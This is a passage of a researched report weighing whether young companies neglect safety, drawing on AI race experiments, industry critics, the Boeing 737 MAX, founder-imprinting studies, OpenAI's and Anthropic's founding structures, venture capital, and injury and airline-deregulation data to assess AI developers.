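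There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% didn't significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. In later exploratory analysis, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind took more than those who were ahead. Every player had a rival, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer people's choices would be without one.

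### What people close to the industry say

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and two weeks later published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety," Benton (2026) writes, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton includes Anthropic in this, and thinks luck is part of why it has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Benton also writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

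Benton gives two reasons why the companies can't easily fix this themselves. They could face antitrust liability if they agreed with each other to show restraint. And outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check them against minimum standards. Benton has inside knowledge of the problem, but was about to join METR, an organization that does such assessments, and so also has a professional interest in the remedy.

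Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute, puts more of the blame on missing regulation. He told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that companies have an incentive to release products before their competitors "even if they have the best intentions". Tegmark said that a health inspector has to check the kitchen of a new sandwich shop in New York before it sells anything, but that nobody has to inspect a superintelligent AI before its release. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. In the two-company example, a hasty company that failed the inspection couldn't sell its product and would lose its lead.

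The money at stake is growing, too. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. AI companies have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that staff at the companies keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Kokotajlo doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely. He runs the AI Futures Project, the source of Gan's 75% figure, so his view and Gan's results aren't independent.

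Mills also reports the opposite view, that the threat of civil or criminal liability will make companies build safe products. But the judgment-proof effect makes that threat weakest for the largest disasters. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks people can work out how to scale AI safely, partly by making models open.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

If competition and weak oversight matter more than age, they should be able to damage safety at an old company with a long engineering tradition. Boeing was about a century old when its 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

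After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing cut costs and tried to avoid any delay. Managers put up countdown clocks to remind staff of the schedule, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020).

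The new plane had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. Boeing didn't share this result with its customers or the regulator.

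The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, had let Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases where these employees failed to pass important information to the FAA. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as proof that the rules needed repair.

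Boeing's problems continued in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the four bolts that should have secured it were missing. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate "training, guidance and oversight" (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). They also found that Boeing's system for spotting risks had been inadequate for the previous two years, and that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix known problems with its records. Stinchcombe's argument would lead us to expect poor training and unreliable routines at a startup, rather than at a company as old as Boeing.

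So age doesn't guarantee good safety practice. But Boeing, like Theranos, was chosen as an example because it failed, so it can't show how old companies behave on average. The rivalry with Airbus also can't fully explain Boeing's failure, since Airbus faced the same rivalry.

### Rivals in the same market behave differently

Competition also can't explain why some AI developers take more care than others if they all face the same competition, so company leaders evidently have some choice. Kulp reports that in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned a C+ or C overall, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D-.

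Defenders of the competition view can reply that rivals in one market don't all face the same pressure. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a strong team can be more cautious than a weak one without falling behind, and the volunteers in the race experiment took more risks when they were behind. This might explain why three leading developers had the highest grades. The explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta has vast resources and still scored poorly.

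They can also say that competition explains why the level of safety is low across the industry, but not why companies differ. Every company in that index got a D or an F on planning for existential risk. Competitive pressure on all of them could explain those grades, but it could also be that nobody yet knows how to make a good plan.

### Whether customers can punish unsafe companies

Competition sometimes improves conduct, because customers who dislike what a company does can go elsewhere. Chen, Su and colleagues looked for this effect in 8,427 listed US companies between 2000 and 2018 in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?* They measured competition by how closely a company's description of its products matched the changes its rivals were making to theirs. In the third of company-years with the most competition, 7.4% had at least one recorded violation, compared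 with 17% in the third with the least.

Part of that gap arises because companies with violations tend to be bigger. But after Chen and colleagues controlled for size, profitability and industry, one standard deviation more competition was still associated with penalties about 30% lower. Violations also fell at companies whose industries had large tariff cuts, which expose them to foreign rivals. Even so, the researchers don't claim that competition caused the difference.

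The proposed explanation is that violations hurt a company more when its customers, workers and investors have alternatives. Sales growth was lower after violations, especially in competitive markets. This was true even of environmental violations, which often harm people who aren't customers. Buyers may therefore care about harm to strangers when they learn of it.

A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data, and it can switch to another developer. It is much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, guards its models badly against theft, or uses an unreleased model internally without monitoring it. Even Boeing's airline customers, which had their own pilots and engineers, didn't know that a warning light meant to show when sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes they were buying.

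Chen and colleagues counted violations that a government agency or court had recorded, most commonly breaches of workplace safety rules. Customers in those markets could react because someone else had inspected the companies. The accident and near-miss reporting that Benton proposes would give AI customers similar information, but a company that reported honestly might lose business while a less candid rival kept its customers.

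## The view that a company founded for safety can be an exception

The founders of a new company can hire people who care about safety, give them authority and write a commitment to safety into the company's legal documents before anyone has built a career on working differently. To do the same, an older company has to take power and budgets away from people who already have them. If founders want safety to be a priority and their early choices last, being young could make a company more careful.

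Scholars call the lasting effect of founding conditions "imprinting" and trace the idea to the same 1965 chapter in which Stinchcombe described the liability of newness. *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that early decisions can shape a company's strategy, identity and culture long afterward, partly because they reinforce themselves. For example, cautious people may hire other cautious people. But imprinting should preserve bad founding choices as well as good ones, so a company founded in haste should stay hasty. The argument therefore predicts that some young companies will be unusually careful, but not that young companies are more careful on average.

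### How long founders' choices last

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested for imprinting in young technology companies in Silicon Valley. In 1994, Baron, Burton and Hannan identified 676 companies that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees (*The Road Taken*, 1996). They approached 250 of these, and 100 agreed to take part. Later rounds brought the total to 177.

The researchers asked founders whether they had started with an "organizational model or blueprint in mind," and about two-thirds of the first 100 could describe one. One founder, who wanted the company to feel like a family, remembered that at Hewlett-Packard "Bill Hewlett still flipped hamburgers for us at the company picnic." Another founder's model was "you work, you get paid."

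The researchers sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the company, how it would choose them and how it would control their work. The answers could combine in 36 ways, but five combinations covered more than half of the companies. The table uses counts from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which had usable interviews for 156 companies. The last column shows how many companies still had a chief executive who described the founder's model when the researchers visited.

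| Model | What keeps employees | How the company chooses them | How it controls their work | Founded on it | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peer pressure and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Emotional attachment | Fit with the culture | Peer pressure and culture | 11 | 7 |
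| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

Of these 86 companies, 46 (53%) had kept their founder's model. That is fairly weak persistence, since the typical company was only about six years old at the time. But founders' choices had effects that outlasted the model itself. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the size of a company's administration was related to its founder's original model but not to its current chief executive's.

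Companies that changed their model lost more employees, and Baron and colleagues found that the extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff. Hannan and colleagues then followed 154 companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no clear difference by itself. None of the companies founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only 11 of them. If each had had the average 18% chance of failing, there would still have been an 11% chance that all of them survived.

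These findings suggest that a company that recruits people by promising caution may lose its most experienced staff if it breaks the promise, which gives its leaders a reason to keep it. But the project studied employment, not safety. Baron and colleagues also couldn't tell when each company had changed its employment model, so high turnover may have prompted some of the changes.

Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007) that the star and commitment models help startups succeed, but that formal or autocratic control works better as a company expands, and that switching to it is dangerous. A frontier AI developer with thousands of employees can't rely on peer pressure to get every model tested. It needs formal procedures and must add them without driving away the people who joined because they trusted its culture.

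### What OpenAI and Anthropic set up

OpenAI's founders tried to keep financial pressure out of the organization. Its December 2015 announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit whose research would be "free from financial obligations" and that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. It would encourage its researchers to publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world.

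OpenAI's 2015 announcement originally mentioned safety in only one word. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote it as saying that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website says "as possible". Neither version includes rules for testing AI systems or delaying their release.

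OpenAI's independence from investors lasted little more than three years. In 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors and employees a limited return, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says its founders started the company because they thought AI might have as much impact as the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well. Anthropic was a business from the start, so the founders relied on its legal form to protect its purpose.

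Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This form lets directors weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Willison (2026) quotes the mission in Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". In later certificates, the mission ended instead with "the long term benefit of humanity".

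Anthropic also designed a trust whose five members would have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that they would choose some of the company's directors at first and eventually a majority, and that the company had been developing the plan since it was founded.

Both sets of founders thought about what might corrupt their organizations. But a mission to act "responsibly" doesn't specify how many weeks to spend testing a model or who can stop its release. The Stanford project found lasting effects from founders' ideas about hiring and supervision, which employees experience every day. A legal purpose will have a similar effect only if directors and managers turn it into routines.

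### Money, scarce researchers and customers

A company founded for safety may also find it easier to keep its purpose in AI than in other industries, partly because the leading developers have plenty of money. Aguirre found that startups dropped social programs partly because they had no staff or cash to spare, and promised themselves they would resume them later. Anthropic now has enough cash to hire safety staff while it grows. But compute is harder to divide, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time.

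Another reason is that developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and can easily find work elsewhere or even start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. The risk of losing them gives a developer a reason to listen to them. But when such a researcher leaves, the company loses a cautious voice, and Benton's account of colleagues who feel trapped suggests that many are reluctant to go.

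Customers may also pay for some safety work, because they want AI systems that follow instructions and tell the truth. Anthropic gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The company counts this as safety research even though it also makes the product more valuable. It distinguishes this work from research into whether a model's good behavior can be trusted, such as studies of the model's internal workings. Customers will probably pay less for this second kind, since they can't easily see its results.

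### The case for doing safety research at the frontier

Anthropic says it builds AI despite its worries about the technology because some safety research requires the most capable models. Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how the methods perform as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need to have studied them to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

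In *The Checklist*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the current stage of AI development, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. He argues that without enough compute, or after a failed training run, Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute.

Anthropic acknowledges that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. By its account, it began releasing Claude once the model's lead over the best public models had narrowed. Holding back a product that was ahead of the market is a commercial sacrifice, so it is better evidence of the founders' intentions than a mission statement.

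But the argument can justify almost any pace, because if safety research requires a frontier model, the company has to speed up whenever its rivals do. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, who all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak also asks why other developers would pay attention to safety work that Anthropic publishes.

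A company founded for safety also adds a competitor to the race. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams choose full safety when skill (*μ*) is 2, enmity (*e*) is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a third team joins and responds to the same incentives, each team's safety level falls to two-thirds and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33%. To offset this, the new company would have to be much more careful than those incentives would lead it to be, or make its rivals more careful.

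### Doubts that spending is too low

This all assumes that AI developers should spend more on safety than they do. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably disagree. The $50 million measure in the earlier example was worth buying because it halved a 2% risk. If the risk had been 0.02%, halving it would have been worth only $1 million to society, and a company that declined the measure wouldn't have been underinvesting.

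Anthropic describes possible "optimistic scenarios" in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient to make advanced AI behave as intended, but it doesn't claim that we are in one. The main dangers in these scenarios would be misuse, extensions of familiar faults such as offensive output, and disruption to jobs and the international balance of power. Spending more on controlling superhuman systems would achieve little, and delaying useful products would postpone their benefits.

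It is hard to know whether the optimistic or pessimistic scenarios for AI safety are correct. Anthropic warns that even the most pessimistic ones could look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so a good record so far is weak evidence that a company spends enough on safety. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is also evidence against existing methods being enough. But it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and people who disagree about that risk will still disagree about how much to spend.

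### When investors' aims displace the founders'

Founders who want to protect a purpose usually still need money. Aguirre spent more than five years studying six companies that were founded with stated social goals and then took outside investment, using about 150 interviews, observation and company documents. Aguirre found that venture capital shifted every company's attention to rapid growth and a profitable sale or stock market listing, which weakened its social goals. Venture capital funds usually last about ten years and have to return cash to their own investors by the end.

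Buffer, which makes tools for managing social media accounts, took unusual care to avoid this. It was founded to promote workers' well-being and openness as well as to make money. It raised only $3.5 million, gave up just 6% of the company and no board seat, and chose a lead investor with a stated commitment to social goals. The company became very profitable, but it grew too slowly to interest that investor. Its founder eventually spent $3.3 million, about half the company's cash, to buy out nearly all the investors.

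The other company Aguirre studied closely, given the pseudonym Pantry Mate, sells software to kitchens and wanted to reduce food waste and workers' stress. It raised over $14 million from a conventional VC fund and an "impact" fund, which seeks social benefits as well as profits. Pantry Mate later laid off its head of sustainability, even though the impact fund raised concerns. It also ended a four-day week after three months, although the founders and investors supported the shorter week and employees' well-being had improved. Staff worried that such projects would reduce investors' returns. One manager said that people who wanted "the slow grow, low risk route" shouldn't join a startup.

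The Pantry Mate case is a serious problem for the idea that good founders and sympathetic investors are enough. Nobody had to order the company to abandon its goals, because employees had already absorbed what a venture-backed company was supposed to do. Investors can also leave an imprint on a company, which may compete with the founders'. A frontier AI developer could never use Buffer's solution of buying out its investors with half its cash, because it needs billions of dollars.

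Still, all six companies took outside investment, so Aguirre couldn't compare them with similar companies that didn't. None went public. Aguirre presents the research as a way to understand how social goals weaken, not how often they do. Safety may also be easier to defend than a four-day week, since an unsafe AI system can damage the company's own business.

Theodore Khoury and two colleagues compared companies with and without VC funding. Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding* reports that VC-backed companies had poorer records of socially responsible practice, which covers matters such as fair wages and carbon emissions. Their records improved over time, but more slowly than other companies' did. But VC-backed companies did significantly better when their investors had a responsible outlook and considered people other than shareholders.

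This result suggests that the choice of investor matters, which supports the case for exceptions, although responsible investors may choose companies that are already responsible. The result is also compatible with Aguirre's findings, because a company with responsible investors could lose some of its social goals and still have a better record than its peers. Neither study measured efforts to prevent accidents, so they are better evidence about whether founding aims survive than about safety.

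### What the three views predict

The three views overlap, and more than one could be partly right. Their predictions differ most clearly when other things, such as size and resources, are equal.

| | Startups neglect safety because of what they are | Competition and weak accountability matter more | A company founded for safety can be an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | Young companies take less care and improve as they mature | Age makes little difference | Founding aims matter more than age, and their effects last |
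| **Growth** | Fast growth reduces care | Growth matters less than pressure from rivals | Careful companies stay careful as they grow |
| **Founder control** | Control by founders reduces care | Founders and hired managers behave alike under the same pressure | Control helps if the founders put safety first, and otherwise may hurt |
| **Differences among AI developers** | Young developers do worse than old ones, especially in ordinary processes such as security | All fall short, and those under most pressure do worst | Developers founded for safety do better than others of the same age |

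## Whether younger companies have more injuries, accidents and violations

Most research that directly compares the safety records of young and old companies covers worker injuries or the airlines that entered the US market after 1978.

### Injuries at new companies

Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser (2014), in *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*, studied Pennsylvania companies that operated from a single site between 2001 and 2005. They counted injuries that kept someone off work, using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers employees hurt on the job. Across all the companies, age had little relationship to injuries, and if anything, newer companies looked safer.

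Among companies that had reported at least one injury in 2000, however, the risk of injury in later years fell with company age. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with new companies systematically failing to report injuries.

The detection problem arises here too, because a company with no claims may have had injuries it didn't report. But a company that reported an injury in 2000 evidently knew how to report one and was willing to, so its later record is more trustworthy.

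Suppose 1,000 new companies each have a 10% chance of an injury every year, and 1,000 old ones each have a 6% chance. Every old company reports its injuries, but half of the new ones never do. The records will show injuries at 50 new companies and 60 old ones, so the new companies will look safer. The true difference will show up if we follow only the companies that reported an injury, because all of them are companies that report. The next year, about 10% of the 50 new companies will report another injury, compared with about 6% of the 60 old ones.

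Company size is another possible explanation, besides underreporting. Almost every company with 500 manual workers has an injury in any given year, whereas a company with five workers that has one may well be unusually dangerous. New companies tend to be small, so looking only at companies with a past injury could pick out the most dangerous new ones even if everybody reports honestly. A comparison has to account carefully for size to rule this out. The restricted group also leaves out every company founded after 2000, so it can't show how dangerous a company's first year is.

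New companies in Ontario had more recorded injuries. Emile Tompa and Miao Fang studied claims there between 1998 and 2002, adjusting for each company's industry and for large changes in its staff. Companies that had opened in the current or previous year had a 25% higher claim rate than others, according to the Institute for Work & Health (2009), where both researchers worked. Seabury and colleagues give Tompa and Fang's figure for injuries that caused lost working time as 13%, so the gap must have been even larger for minor injuries. If new companies had been hiding the injuries that are easiest to hide, we would expect the gap to be smaller for minor injuries.

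Much of this gap could come from new workers rather than new companies. In another Ontario study, Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith found that workers in their first month on a job had four times as many lost-time claims as those who had held their job for more than a year. In the second month, they had about twice as many. If their rate then fell to that of the longer-serving workers, they would have a third more claims in their first year than in later ones.

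Suppose old companies replace a quarter of their workers every year, and new companies do the same after their first year. Over their first two years, new companies would have about 12% more lost-time claims than old ones, even if both took the same care. That is close to the 13% that Tompa and Fang found. Training might reduce new workers' risk, but more than three-quarters of Canadian employees in their first year at a job said they had received no safety training.

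The Safety Mag's *New small businesses often lack basic safety management, IWH study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 851 Ontario businesses that had registered one to three years earlier. The researchers asked about nine basic steps for preventing injuries, such as looking up legal requirements and systematically identifying hazards. About a quarter of the businesses had taken none of them, and almost two-thirds had taken fewer than two. Businesses were more likely to have started taking these steps if their owners knew more about safety and felt more confident about managing it, which fits Stinchcombe's idea that people in new organizations have to learn unfamiliar jobs. But the survey didn't include older businesses, and half of those it covered had two to five employees, so their lack of safety management may have been due to their size.

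### Small companies and small sites

Young companies are usually small, so any comparison by age can confuse the effects of age and size. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, analyzed 17,481 workplace deaths that US safety inspectors investigated between 1992 and 2001. They studied deaths because they believed small companies were especially likely to underreport less serious injuries.

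In most industries, sites with fewer than 20 workers had death rates 4 to 10 times as high as sites in the safest size group. But among sites of the same size, the size of the company that owned them made little difference. A small branch of a large company was about as dangerous as a small independent business, and sometimes more so. Among manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers, those owned by the smallest companies had the lowest death rate.

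The researchers, working for the think tank RAND, could think of only one explanation for this last result, which is that an owner who is on site may feel more responsible for the workers' safety than a hired manager does. They called this speculative and had no other evidence for it, but it is the opposite of the idea that founders' control makes companies careless. They also warned that companies may do their most dangerous work at small sites, in which case the small sites wouldn't be causing the danger.

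### Airlines after deregulation

Airlines are a better test in some ways, because a plane crash is hard to hide and the FAA regulates safety at all US airlines. In 1978 Congress ended government control of fares and routes, and dozens of new airlines started flying.

*Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) compared passengers' risk of dying on a flight on new and established airlines. From 1979 to 1986, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines, almost 14 times as high, according to a research review, *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991). Only three of the new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one.

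Three crashes suggest that the difference was real, but they are too few to measure it precisely. If everyone on board died in all three, a risk of 1 in 870,000 implies that the new airlines made about 2.6 million flights. At the established airlines' risk, that many flights would produce about 0.2 such crashes on average, and the chance of three or more would be less than 0.2%. Barnett and Higgins also found the difference statistically significant. But if one of the three planes had landed safely, the new airlines would have looked 9 times as dangerous instead of 14. A conventional 95% range for the true figure is about 3 to 40 times.

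Barnett and Higgins point out that most of the new airlines had perfect records. But three crashes are also too few to show that a few bad airlines were responsible for the high average. If all 19 airlines had been equally dangerous and had made the same number of flights, the expected number without a fatal crash would still have been about 16.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler reached a more favorable conclusion about new airlines. They looked at all accidents between 1982 and 1985, not just fatal ones. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) reports that new airlines had a higher accident rate on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rose suggests the lack of significance may be partly because accident rates varied greatly among the 25 new airlines in their sample, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

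Kanafani and Keeler also found that new airlines, if anything, spent more of their resources on maintenance than large established ones did. This is rare direct evidence about safety spending, and it counts against the claim that new companies underinvest. But a new airline might spend more because it flies older planes or has too few planes to maintain them cheaply, and it could still do less maintenance than it should.

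The table shows how the results Rose reviewed depend on what the researchers counted.

| Researchers | Period | What they counted | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Passengers' risk of death per flight | Almost 14 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per departure | About 4 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
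| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
| Evans | 1970s and 1980s | All accidents per departure, other things equal | Less than half as high |

New airlines did badly on fatal accidents but not on accidents in general. In Rose's own research on 35 airlines, those with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, but experience had at most a weak effect on the total number of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the largest established ones, perhaps because the new airlines' pilots had less experience or training. Evans suggested that new airlines might have had fewer accidents overall because regulators watched them more closely.

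The results also depend on which airlines count as new. Most of the studies included Pacific Southwest Airlines, which had flown within California since 1948 and was new only to interstate flights. They also included an airline that had flown charters for years before it offered scheduled flights. It is similarly difficult to choose a founding date for Google DeepMind or xAI.

### The first five years of an airline

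*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared 79 airlines in their first five years with established airlines between 1990 and 1994. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines. They also had 52% more incidents, which are less serious events such as engine malfunctions, and the FAA began twice as many enforcement actions against them for suspected violations.

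The next table breaks this down by year, using GAO data from Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate “Long-standing Problems”* (1997). All figures are per 100,000 departures.

| Year of operation | Accidents | Incidents | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| Second | 0.45 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| Third | 0.75 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
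| Fourth | 1.02 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 0.35 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Established airlines | 0.36 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

In their first year, new airlines had incidents no more often than established ones. The rate then roughly doubled, and by the fifth year it was back to normal. If unsettled roles and routines were the main cause, the first year should have been the worst. FAA officials told GAO they didn't know the reason but theorized that the airlines' fleets had grown faster than their ability to train staff and maintain planes.

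The overall accident rates exaggerate the effect of age, because new and established airlines mostly flew different kinds of planes. Commuter airlines, which generally fly small aircraft and have more accidents, made 86% of the new airlines' departures but only 34% of the established airlines'. If new airlines of each type had matched the accident rate of established airlines of the same type, they would have had about 9.5 accidents. They had 13, which is 37% more, compared with the 67% more that the overall rates suggest. At the established airlines' rates for each type, chance alone would produce 13 or more accidents about one time in six.

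Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from new large airlines, which had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures compared with 0.30 at established ones. The new airlines' rate is based on only four accidents, though at the established airlines' rate they would probably have had one or none. New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones.

The detection problem affects the enforcement figures. The FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones, and began about eight times as many enforcement actions against them per departure. It inspected new and established commuter airlines about equally often, and began only 12% more actions against the new ones. If the new large airlines had three times as many inspections per departure, and each inspection was equally likely to lead to an enforcement action, they would have faced three times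 as many actions even if they were as careful as established airlines. The remaining difference, a factor of nearly three, could reflect worse conduct. GAO found no clear sign that the FAA was concentrating its inspections on the airlines with the most problems.

ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993, became the best-known example of a dangerous new airline. In May 1996 one of its planes crashed in the Florida Everglades after oxygen generators started a fire in the cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent the generators for loading without the safety caps that should have kept them from going off. GAO notes that an airline can lose control of maintenance and other work that it contracts out, a concern the FAA had acknowledged in its review of ValuJet. Old airlines can also outsource maintenance, but a new one may have little choice if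 it hasn't built its own workshops. The crash happened after the period GAO studied, so it didn't affect the figures above.

ValuJet's safety problems were not typical of low-cost airlines. Learmount's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation* reports on a San Jose State University study of the largest US airlines of each type between 2000 and 2004. The four low-cost airlines had 2.38 accidents per million departures, compared with 4.98 at the five traditional airlines and 3.91 at the four regional ones. Flores, who wrote the study, credited the low-cost airlines' simpler organizations and their choice to fly a single type of modern jet.

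This is better evidence about low costs than about youth. Southwest, the largest US low-cost airline, had been flying since 1971. The study covered only four low-cost airlines, one of which had no accidents, so the averages may also reflect particular companies more than the business model. And it included only the most successful low-cost airlines, long after many of their early competitors had closed.

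### How survival distorts comparisons by age

Many new companies soon close, which can skew comparisons between old and new companies. If careless companies tend to close early, old companies will look safer on average even if no company ever improves. The opposite will happen if careful companies tend to close early.

Suppose 100 careful companies injure 2% of their workers each year, 100 careless ones injure 4%, and none of them changes its behavior. If they are all the same size, the average is 3% when they are new. If 60 careful companies and 40 careless ones are still open ten years later, the survivors' average will be 2.8%. If 40 careful and 60 careless companies survive instead, it will be 3.2%.

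*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) found that safer organizations were more likely to close, the opposite of what most of the research team had expected. The study followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and measured safety by disabling claims, which cover injuries that keep someone off work for at least three days or seem likely to disable them permanently. Organizations with such claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

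The data couldn't show why this happened. In INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business Will Fail*, Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, argues that safety is costly and that giving people more work and less slack makes companies more productive but also more dangerous.

Companies that survive longer could also have more claims because there are more years in which one can occur. Suppose every company has a 5% chance of a claim each year, and half close after 2 years and half after 20, for reasons unrelated to safety. About 10% of the short-lived companies will ever have a claim, compared with 64% of the long-lived ones. Companies with a claim will therefore last almost 18 years on average, and companies without one about 7. Injuries would seem to help companies survive, even though they have no effect on survival in this example.

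Company size can mislead in the same way. If each worker has a 1% chance of a claim every year, a company with 5 workers has about a 5% chance of at least one claim in a given year, and a company with 100 workers has about a 63% chance. If large companies also survive longer, claims and survival will be correlated even when neither affects the other.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by comparing companies that are still open at the same age and counting only the claims each has had by then, and can reduce the second by comparing companies of similar size. Pagell and colleagues cite statistical work on measures that change during a company's life. They also compared organizations of similar size and adjusted for industry, growth and output per worker. These steps make it less likely that the whole result is spurious. But some of their adjustments relied on rough proxies, and a failing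 company may have few injuries because it has little work.

If the result is right, it complicates the case against startups, because larger and older organizations benefited most from having claims. Those with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, unless the claims cost more than about $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens. Organizations with fewer than 30 employees benefited little or not at all. High claim costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing companies, so the researchers concluded that these companies had more reason to protect their workers but probably less money to do it. Young companies might therefore take less care because they can't afford more, while older ones might do so because it helps them survive.

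The result also means that individual companies may become safer as they age even when a study finds no difference between young and old companies, as Seabury and colleagues did overall. This could happen if careful companies close more often, leaving a larger share of careless ones among the older companies. Following the same companies over time would separate these effects.

It is less clear whether the airlines that closed were the less safe ones. Rose notes that most of the 19 new jet airlines in Barnett and Higgins's study had gone out of business by 1991. Only three of them had a fatal accident during the study period, so fatal accidents probably didn't cause most of the closures. But GAO's fifth-year group includes only airlines that survived that long, and its record may be good partly because less safe airlines had already closed.

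### What carries over to AI developers

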